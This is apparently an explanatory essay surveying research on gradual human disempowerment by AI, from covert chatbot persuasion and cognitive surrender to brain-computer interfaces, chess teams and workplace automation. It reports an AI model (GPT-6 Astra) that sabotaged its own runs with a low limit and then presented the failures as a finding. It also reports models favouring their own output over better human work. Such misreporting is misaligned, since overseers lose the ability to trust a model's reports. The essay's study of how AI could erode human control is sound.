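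Oberman also leaves out loss of skill, always comparing people with what they could do at the start, even though the driver has since forgotten the roads. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this loss in a different model. Learners gain skill by practising and lose it by delegating, and they delegate more whenever the AI does better work than they do. The model has two stable outcomes. People either become highly skilled and stop delegating, or delegate everything and lose their skill.

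Small differences at the start can decide between these outcomes. With one choice of settings, someone exactly as skilled as the AI eventually loses the skill if they begin by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and recovers full independence if they begin by delegating less. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to dependence. For someone who starts less skilled than the AI, delegating can improve results at first but make them worse in the long run. These effects can occur even if the adviser does not seek approval.

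Neither model has been fitted to real users, so the 71 rounds, the 64 cultivating messages and the one-third tipping point are not forecasts. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that researchers could estimate the quantities in their model by recording how many tasks people delegate over time and occasionally giving them a randomly chosen task to do without AI.

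## Would people notice?

People can notice AI's influence on themselves, a trend across society, or the fact that the trend amounts to a loss of control, and they can notice one of these without the others. A baker might realise that a chatbot has been choosing the flour, and might learn at a trade fair that most other bakers have stopped choosing theirs too. Concluding that bakers no longer decide what bread the country eats would take a further step. An office worker may know that AI is spreading through every department and still be sure that it has never changed his mind.

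### Real conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is just scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest when they otherwise wouldn't, or draft a public comment for them that misstates what they think.

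Losing a skill doesn't by itself disempower someone. According to Sharma and colleagues, a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way alone, would not be disempowered either, as long as the directions lead where the driver wants to go.

The researchers could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly had an AI model rate each conversation for its *potential* to disempower the user. They found a severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. They also found signs of actual harm. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000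 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

Whether users noticed depended on what had gone wrong. Some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, kept believing them. Users also gave fewer approving ratings than average to conversations in which they acted against their values, and more to those in which they adopted false beliefs. This is not surprising, because an angry reply can show someone within minutes that a message was a mistake, but people can't tell that a belief is false from how it feels.

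The study can't show how many people notice in the end. Someone who follows Claude's advice and regrets it a month later may never tell Claude. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see reliance build up over a year. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may partly reflect a change in who gave ratings or in how much people were willing to confide.

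### Writing suggestions that shift opinions

Experiments can detect influence that people don't report, because researchers can compare those who received it with similar people who did not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. People with an assistant that favoured social media wrote sentences that were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those of people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said it was good, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

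Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Only about a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had inspired or changed their argument. People may therefore be least likely to notice an assistant's bias when they already share it.

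Researchers ran a larger pair of experiments, with 2,582 people, to try to rule out simpler explanations. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 of them wrote about standardised tests in schools. Slanted suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments in a list did. Roughly 30 per cent of the writers with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions moved too.

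For the second experiment, the researchers had measured people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty several weeks earlier, so they could see how much each person's views changed. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither affected how far opinions shifted. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

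Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session, while replaying it for them, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent their time judging the suggestion when they might have been thinking of ideas. Topics from the suggestions turned up in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted.

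The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. They could indeed reject any sentence, but nobody could show them the essay they would have written alone. Similarly, it's easy to check whether the chatbot permits an order from the old mill, but much harder to know whether the baker would still be thinking about the old mill without the chatbot.

These experiments measured opinions shortly after people wrote, so they do not show whether the change lasts. Asking people whether the suggestions were balanced is also an imperfect way to test whether they noticed a bias. People persuaded by the suggestions may sincerely find them balanced, so the answers partly reflect how persuaded they were.

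### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone gives a tool a limited task but keeps control of the reasoning. The baker is offloading when the chatbot adds up three invoices, but surrenders the choice of mill by accepting the chatbot's pick without reading the reasons.

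Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a loaf and a roll cost £1.10 together, and the loaf costs £1 more than the roll, how much does the roll cost? Most people first think of 10p, but the answer is 5p. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven of these puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

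| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **No chatbot available** | 46% |
| **Chatbot available and right** | 71% |
| **Chatbot available and wrong** | 32% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. That figure exaggerates its influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The drop from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

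The result most directly relevant to noticing is that people with access to the chatbot were on average 77 per cent confident in their answers, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. In a related series of experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

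Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, bringing the total to 1,372 participants. In one, people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved their performance but did not remove the pattern. The baker never gets such clear feedback, because no one tells the baker after each delivery which mill would have been best.

Trick puzzles are an unusual test, though. People had good reason to expect the chatbot, ChatGPT, to be right more than half the time, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible. The experiments show that people often fail to catch an AI's mistakes, but not that they fail to realise how much they rely on it, since everyone who opened the chat window knew they had done so.

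### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants were doing tasks that researchers had set. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence under conditions closer to ordinary use and found much less influence.

The researchers built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. Over the first four weeks, people got used to the chatbot and came to trust it slightly more. The researchers then divided them into groups at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those other groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that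 openly tried to change their minds.

The researchers then treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was probably real but about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

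The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer talk towards economics. This explains only part of the small effect. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was about twice as large, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

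Some people seem to have noticed. Users of the covert chatbot rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and about 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. We can't tell from an average how many people noticed. If one person in fifteen raised their rating by two points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by 0.13.

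Velez and colleagues' result can be reconciled with the writing experiments, because the writing assistants offered opinions on the subject people were trying to write about. In an earlier part of their study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media, and a chatbot with a hidden slant moved opinions about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert remarks later did. About 60 per cent of that shift remained three weeks later. Covert influence therefore seems to be stronger when people bring up the subject themselves, as the baker does with flour.

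*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books in two experiments with 2,012 participants, very few of whom detected it. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that although people judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, they gave about as much to charity after talking to either as they did without advice.

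Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, so they expect covert persuasion to work even less well in a heated election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive messages. The effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys, but these covered only eight weeks, and a drift might take decades.

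The experiment also tests a different danger from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. The researchers tested whether a company could secretly push its users towards a particular opinion, but institutions can come to depend on AI without any such push. The baker could lose control of the shop to a chatbot that has never argued for anything. The result is reassuring about secret campaigns, but it provides little evidence about reliance, which the researchers did not measure.

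### Noticing without resisting

People often don't resist an influence even after they learn about it. If they did, failing to notice it at first would matter less. When researchers told the shoppers what the chatbot had been doing, the share who valued their choice fell by only about five percentage points, and the great majority kept the book, though some may simply have liked it.

Labeling AI-written messages doesn't seem to help much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Most believed the labels saying whether AI or a human expert wrote them, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. Perhaps they shouldn't have, since an argument may be equally good whoever writes it.

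In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options with the help of an AI that worked their personal details into its arguments. They noticed this without being told and acknowledged the AI's influence, but they still changed their rankings and did not think less of it. Flattery may work similarly. The Transmitter describes an experiment from 30 years ago in which people responded to a computer's flattery even though they knew it came from a machine.

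People can also follow AI while distrusting it. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside other users' reviews, then said which had helped them more. The AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it more helpful. Warnings that AI makes mistakes would not correct this, because these people were already sceptical of AI but misjudged what had changed their minds.

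"Unnoticed" is a slightly misleading word for the danger. Some people will know that a chatbot influences them, just as people know that advertising does, and will keep taking its advice because each piece seems good enough.

### Getting used to slow change

Writers on gradual change often repeat a false story about a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. A healthy frog tries to get out as the water becomes uncomfortable. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that the frogs that stayed were those whose brains he had removed.

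People may be worse than frogs at noticing gradual change, at least judging by how they talk about the weather. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, compared over two billion Twitter posts with local temperatures across the United States. People posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but much less after a few years of similar temperatures. They seemed to judge what was normal mainly by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

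An example with invented numbers shows how a moving standard like this could hide a large change. Suppose AI makes 10 per cent of a country's important decisions, and the share rises by two percentage points a year. Someone who compares the present with the average of two to eight years ago is looking back about five years, so they see a rise of ten points. Forty years later, AI makes 90 per cent of the decisions and people have lost most of those they used to make, but someone making the same comparison still sees a rise of only ten points.

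Moore and colleagues also found that after people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, those temperatures still made the tone of their posts more negative. So their silence didn't mean they had become comfortable with the weather. If the same holds for AI, people might still be unhappy with it after they stop talking about it.

The comparison has limits. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and people can notice something without posting about it. An official who used to decide benefit claims will probably remember doing so more clearly than anyone remembers a cool February. Most people also know that the climate is warming, largely because scientists kept and published temperature records. With AI, too, noticing a trend may depend more on measurement than on memory, which is a good reason to collect the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

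How the records are presented also matters. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed people either a graph of a town's temperatures or a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both reflected the same warming. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake chart judged the effect of climate change to be clearly greater, apparently because the years without ice looked like a sudden break. A graph of AI's share of decisions might likewise worry people less than a list of the years in which ministers wrote the budget themselves. The experiments measured only people's judgments, though, not whether they acted on them.

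AI may already have changed how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in speech after its release. Some speakers may have been reading AI-polished text, but Bryce Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also found a moderate rise in the use of such words in unscripted podcasts, and no consistent change in the use of their synonyms.

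Presumably few of these speakers decided to talk more like a chatbot, but researchers didn't ask them in either study, and neither study can fully rule out that the words were becoming fashionable anyway. Saying "delve" more often is also very different from giving up control of anything. The studies make it plausible that a habit can spread from machines to people without anybody choosing it, and they show that researchers can detect this within a couple of years by counting words.

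### Whether people see a loss of control

Many people already say they have too little control over AI. In a survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 55 per cent of American adults and 57 per cent of AI experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In a second Pew survey, of 5,023 adults in June 2025, about six in ten wanted more control. Half were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Most (53 per cent) expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent expected it to make them better.

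These answers count against the idea that the public is oblivious, but they are hard to interpret. Someone who wants more control over AI in their own life may just want to turn off AI search summaries. Pew also asked about AI's effect on people in general, and people tend to believe that the media influence others more than themselves (the third-person effect). So a respondent who worries that AI is weakening people's judgement could be one of the writers who thought a biased assistant was balanced.

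The specific theory of gradual disempowerment had also reached a wide audience by late 2026. On 19 October, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". The headline suggests that the editors expected the idea to be new to most readers. The next day, Landymore (2026) argued in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* that many people are already noticing disempowerment, since they mockingly call acquaintances who let AI plan everything "meat proxies". He also quoted Jay Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, as telling CBS that "a lot of people feel very powerless" because a solution would take a society-wide effort.

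Mockery is good evidence that people notice when others rely on AI, but weaker evidence that they see this as a loss of collective control, because people who joke about a colleague are treating the problem as that colleague's laziness. News coverage shows that the idea is available, but not how many people have read about it or believe it. People who feel powerless may also notice a great deal without putting up the resistance that Jedlička predicts.

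People can also agree on a trend but disagree about what it means. Newspapers reported the record fall in American workers' share of income in 2026, but AI was only one of several possible causes. No statistic directly measures human control, so people have to infer its loss from numbers that also have more familiar explanations.

People would have direct evidence that they had lost control if they tried to change course and failed. Citizens who were mostly content with what AI systems recommended would seldom try, so they might not learn that they had lost control until they wanted something different.

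## Who steers inside a human-machine pair?

Finding out who controls a whole country would be hard, but researchers can test a single person and machine in an afternoon. They can ask someone to reach for the red block instead of the blue one and see where the robotic arm goes. They can also ask who seemed to be moving the arm, but this tests the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. People can have either the feeling or control without the other.

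### An implant that warned of seizures

Surgeons in Australia gave fifteen people with epilepsy an implant that predicted seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software trained on each patient's patterns estimated whether a seizure was likely. The device's only output was this forecast, shown on a hand-held unit. The patient decided whether to take medication, find somewhere safe or carry on.

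Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four felt more confident, most of them because they could do things that the risk of a seizure had kept them from doing. One of the four, Patient 6, could bake and take a bath safely. She had first thought of the device as an alien, but later said "it was me, it became me". Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist. Her device was "always beeping and always red", and she became depressed and felt she had no control over what she was going to do. Patient 4 ignored the signals.

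In every case, the device made forecasts and the patient made decisions, but the patients' sense of control ranged from none at all to Patient 6's feeling that nothing could stop her. Some of this difference may reflect how useful the forecasts were, because a warning that is always on doesn't help anyone plan a day. Gilbert and colleagues point out that interviews can't establish whether people judge their own control accurately, and six patients are too few to show how common each reaction is. Patient 4 was perhaps the least influenced by the device, but probably also benefited least from it.

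The patients did not control whether they could keep the implant. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that one participant, Rita Leggett, had come to feel that the device was part of her, but had to have it removed after the company behind it ran out of money.

### Assistants that finish a movement

Other interfaces do more than advise. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), two people with paralysed limbs used electrodes in their brains to move a robotic arm. They controlled the arm directly in one mode, while in the other, software used a camera to work out which object they wanted and helped the hand reach and grasp it. The hand then kept squeezing until the user sent a strong enough signal to let go. The person chose the object and when to let go, and the machine handled much of the movement in between.

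The machine can only help if it guesses the person's aim, and its guess may be wrong. A simple way to share control is to blend the two commands:

movement = (1 − *m*) × person's command + *m* × machine's command

Here *m* is the weight of the machine's command, between 0 and 1. Suppose the person's signal would move the hand 2 cm left, towards a bottle, but the software predicts that they want a cup and would move it 4 cm right. If *m* is 0.25, the hand moves 0.5 cm left. If *m* is 0.5, it moves 1 cm right. The direction changes when *m* passes one third, even though the person is sending the same signal. A user who keeps signalling left may still get the bottle if the software revises its prediction.

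UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable device that requires no surgery and has an AI co-pilot that infers what the user is trying to do. With the co-pilot, a participant with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many targets with a cursor, according to the study's abstract, quoted by Special Education Today. The participant could also move blocks with a robotic arm, but only with the co-pilot.

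The hit rate was 3.9 times the unaided rate, so about three-quarters of the hits depended on the machine's help. That share doesn't measure how much the machine was in charge. The blocks and their destinations were random, so the software couldn't succeed just by repeating the same movement and had to get the choice from the participant. But the task had few sensible goals. A co-pilot that is good at guessing which of four blocks someone wants might do much worse with a person who wants to push all four onto the floor.

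The machine may also control when it helps. The robot in *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach* turns left or right on the user's mental command, but if the user needs help steering, it interrupts those commands and drives itself. This may prevent a crash, but it also means the user is in charge only while the robot's software doesn't override them.

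Some interfaces leave the person more control. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant in California who drove a real car in Michigan by brain-computer interface. Software decoded the brain signals, but the participant controlled the car's speed and steering with a cursor.

Users don't always want the most help available. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* reports that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, but that users in an earlier study preferred to have more control. But steering by thought is tiring. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system in which users could give detailed commands or just set a goal, and giving the machine more autonomy greatly reduced their workload without reducing their accuracy.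 Someone who insists on steering during a one-hour experiment might therefore let the machine take over after a month of using it at home.

### A reply that somebody else drafted

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He types by moving a cursor with his brain, and has used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft replies on X. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann quotes his explanation: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft".

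Smith can also choose from replies that a chatbot suggests during a conversation. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that a friend had asked him what to give a girlfriend who loved horses. The chatbot suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith, who thought the idea was creative and funny, decided it was the right thing to say.

Information theory offers a rough measure of how much he contributed. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and Claude Shannon, the theory's founder, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter. A writer therefore supplies about 60 bits when writing a 60-letter reply, but only two when choosing one of four suggestions. The machine supplies the rest, partly from data it already has about the writer.

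Two bits can be enough for control if one of the four suggestions is what Smith wants to say. If none is, he can still type his own reply, but this may take minutes, and the conversation may have moved on by then. How easily he can reject all the suggestions therefore matters more than how many bits he supplies. A healthy person with a keyboard can reject a chatbot's draft in seconds, so they have less excuse for sending one that doesn't say what they mean.

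Smith's claim to be responsible is reasonable. A minister is responsible for a speech that an aide wrote, because the minister could have refused to give it. But we learn less about the minister's mind from that speech than from an unscripted answer, and Smith's friends have the same problem with his replies.

### Why the feeling of authorship can mislead

One common theory is that the brain predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the action feels like one's own. This usually works well, because other people's movements seldom match our intentions exactly. A good AI assistant is an exception, because it is meant to produce the result the person intended. The better it predicts what someone wants, the more its work will feel to them like their own.

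Interviews with users fit this theory. *Consent in flux* describes interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine people who had used brain-computer interfaces. One said that on about the second day of training the robotic arm "became my arm", and that she started saying "I moved" instead of "I moved the computer". When the device made mistakes, users tended to blame themselves, and one got cross with themselves for apparently not concentrating properly. The software could have been at fault, but users seem to have thought of that less readily.

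The same illusion can occur without an implant. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a secret accomplice moved a computer mouse together over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. Hearing that object's name just before the stop, which brought the object to mind, made participants more inclined to say they had meant to stop there.

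People can also steer without realizing it. In a method called facilitated communication, helpers supported the hands of people who could not speak, many of them autistic, as they typed messages, including whole letters to their families. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to twelve of these typists and their helpers. Sometimes the typist and helper saw different pictures without knowing it. The typists never correctly named a picture that only they had seen, and some of the answers named what the helper had seen. The helpers were choosing the words but believed they were only steadying a hand.

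Wheeler's method suggests a good test for human-machine pairs. Researchers could give the person and the machine different information or different aims and see whose the result reflects. For example, they could tell Smith something that his chatbot doesn't know and ask him to pass it on. He would surely succeed if he could type his own messages, but if he could only choose from the suggested replies, he might fail, even if the conversation felt like his own.

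### How the human part of a chess team shrank

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer. Kasparov called this Advanced Chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Although the players still made the plans, Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

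By 2005 the most useful human skill in computer-assisted chess had become directing the programs. That year two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Using three ordinary computers, they beat teams that included grandmasters because they knew when to distrust a program and which positions to make it examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better method.

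This result became a popular argument that people would remain useful partners for AI, and the argument held up for a while. In a 2014 tournament, according to the writer Kevin Kelly, mixed teams won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42. But chess programs kept improving, and a person who overrules one today is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Top-level correspondence games, in which players have days to think and may use computers, now mostly end in draws. People can still choose openings and decide where to use computing time, but they rarely find a win that the programs miss.

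The rules still let the human partners choose every move, but if they want to win, they have less and less reason to choose one the program doesn't recommend.

Chess is an imperfect comparison for a bakery or a government because its aim is fixed. A player who prefers beautiful sacrifices to winning will lose to one who doesn't. A baker can decide that the shop should make good rye bread and close on Sundays, even if another plan would earn more. A machine could be better at every task in the bakery and still not be the right one to decide what the bakery is for. But if the shop must make as much money as possible to survive, the baker's situation becomes more like chess.

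### When a person helps and when a person gets in the way

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. They lost on tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising.

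Arithmetic helps explain the losses. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right, and a person overrules ten of them. If the person picks them at random, about nine will have been right and one wrong, so the team's score falls to 82. If the person overrules only five, and four of those were mistakes, the score rises to 93. A person can therefore improve on a machine that is better overall, but only by recognising its mistakes. As the machine improves, there are fewer mistakes to find among more correct answers.

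The systems in those experiments are now old, but later studies found a similar problem with chatbots. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent. The doctors often didn't adopt better answers, which shows that they remained in charge of their own.

In a 2026 Nature Medicine study, Andrew Bean and colleagues found a larger gap among the general public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who relied on whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion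 from the reply.

The chatbots scored 95 per cent when researchers gave them the full written case, but this doesn't show that the person should step aside. In real life, the patient has to describe the symptoms, so the task can't be done without a person. These chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the patient leaves out.

These studies are also hard to use for deciding who steers, because they measure whether the team gets the right answer, which can happen whoever is in charge. A doctor who copied every diagnosis from GPT-4 would have scored higher than the doctors in the trial without contributing anything, while one who overruled it every time would have been in control but often wrong.

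### Where people still steer

The latest evidence from office work is less favourable to AI working alone. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

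A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging about 82 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference matters for control because an organisation that let models judge which work was good enough might not learn that its staff could do better.

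An AI that scores 82 per cent may do less than 82 per cent of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest, and somebody has to find out which ones they are. But Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the standard for each one. Epoch, for example, now partly automates a simple chart-making task, which it dropped from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. The number of tasks that people steer could therefore stay nearly constant while models' scores rise from 40 to 90 per cent, and then fall quickly.

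At Google, a much larger organisation, AI generates 75 per cent of new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because a person can direct work on code that AI writes, just as Smith can direct a conversation in words he didn't write.

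The 88 per cent figure is good evidence that people are still involved, but it doesn't show how much they decide. "Steer or contribute" could cover both an engineer who redesigns a program and one who adds a sentence of instructions. The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit claims also contributed to every case.

How often reviewers reject the machine's work is more informative about who steers. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a run in which the model worked unattended for 11 hours to make one of Google's programs faster. Engineers then accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The model did nearly all the work, but the engineers had chosen the goal, and their six decisions determined what changed. If they had accepted all six, we couldn't tell whether the work was excellent or the review was a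 formality. Google published this example to promote a new model, so it may not be typical of the company's code reviews.

AI may also gain control by choosing which experiments to run, and counts of code changes don't measure this. An engineer could review every line of code for an experiment that no person chose. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at the laboratory now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The laboratory hasn't disclosed how large that part is.

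Google DeepMind's statements about the overall effect are hard to reconcile. Its October report found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and said people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with people directing the work. AI might also do much of the research without speeding up the whole process, if people remain the slowest part of it.

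### From one pair to many

The evidence from pairs makes it fairly safe to predict that if most people feel in charge in a larger merger, such as an institution that decides through AI, this will be weak evidence that they are. The feeling depends on whether results match their intentions, and a good system will usually produce results that do, whoever is steering.

The chess teams give a reason to expect people to contribute less wherever an institution has a fixed aim and a machine pursues it better. They give less reason to expect this where people are still deciding what to aim for. A ministry both pursues fixed aims and decides on new ones, and it may be hard to automate the first kind of work without affecting the second, because officials often discover what they want from a policy by working out its details.

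But humans could control each pair without controlling the combined outcome. Suppose a country's thousand bakers use the same chatbot, and any of them could switch to rye bread by asking for it. Each baker passes the test of control. If 900 never ask and accept the chatbot's usual recommendation, then whoever or whatever sets that recommendation decides what bread most of the country eats. An experiment with one baker could not detect this, because every baker who tried to change course would succeed.

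Researchers can't run Wheeler's test on a government either. They would have to give the people one aim and the machines another, then see which the country followed. An experimenter with a robotic arm knows which block the person wanted, but the people of a country disagree about what they want, and they may have formed some of those wishes with the machine's help.

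## Could people take control back?

Suppose the baker realises what has happened and wants to run the shop again. Other bakeries still use chatbots and sell cheaper bread. The baker has forgotten how to judge flour. The chatbot now buys from forty suppliers whose prices change every hour, more than any person could keep up with. Although the baker's name is on every contract, the suppliers and the bank take their instructions from the chatbot. These are four separate obstacles, and a whole country could face all of them.

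### Rivals that keep delegating

A firm that takes decisions back from AI faces the same competitive pressure that led it to delegate them. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem for countries. If some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least influence.

This obstacle is much bigger for institutions that have rivals. An exporter or an army that went back to human decisions could lose to its rivals. A national tax office doesn't compete for taxpayers, so it could go back to human decisions and survive, though it would cost more to run.

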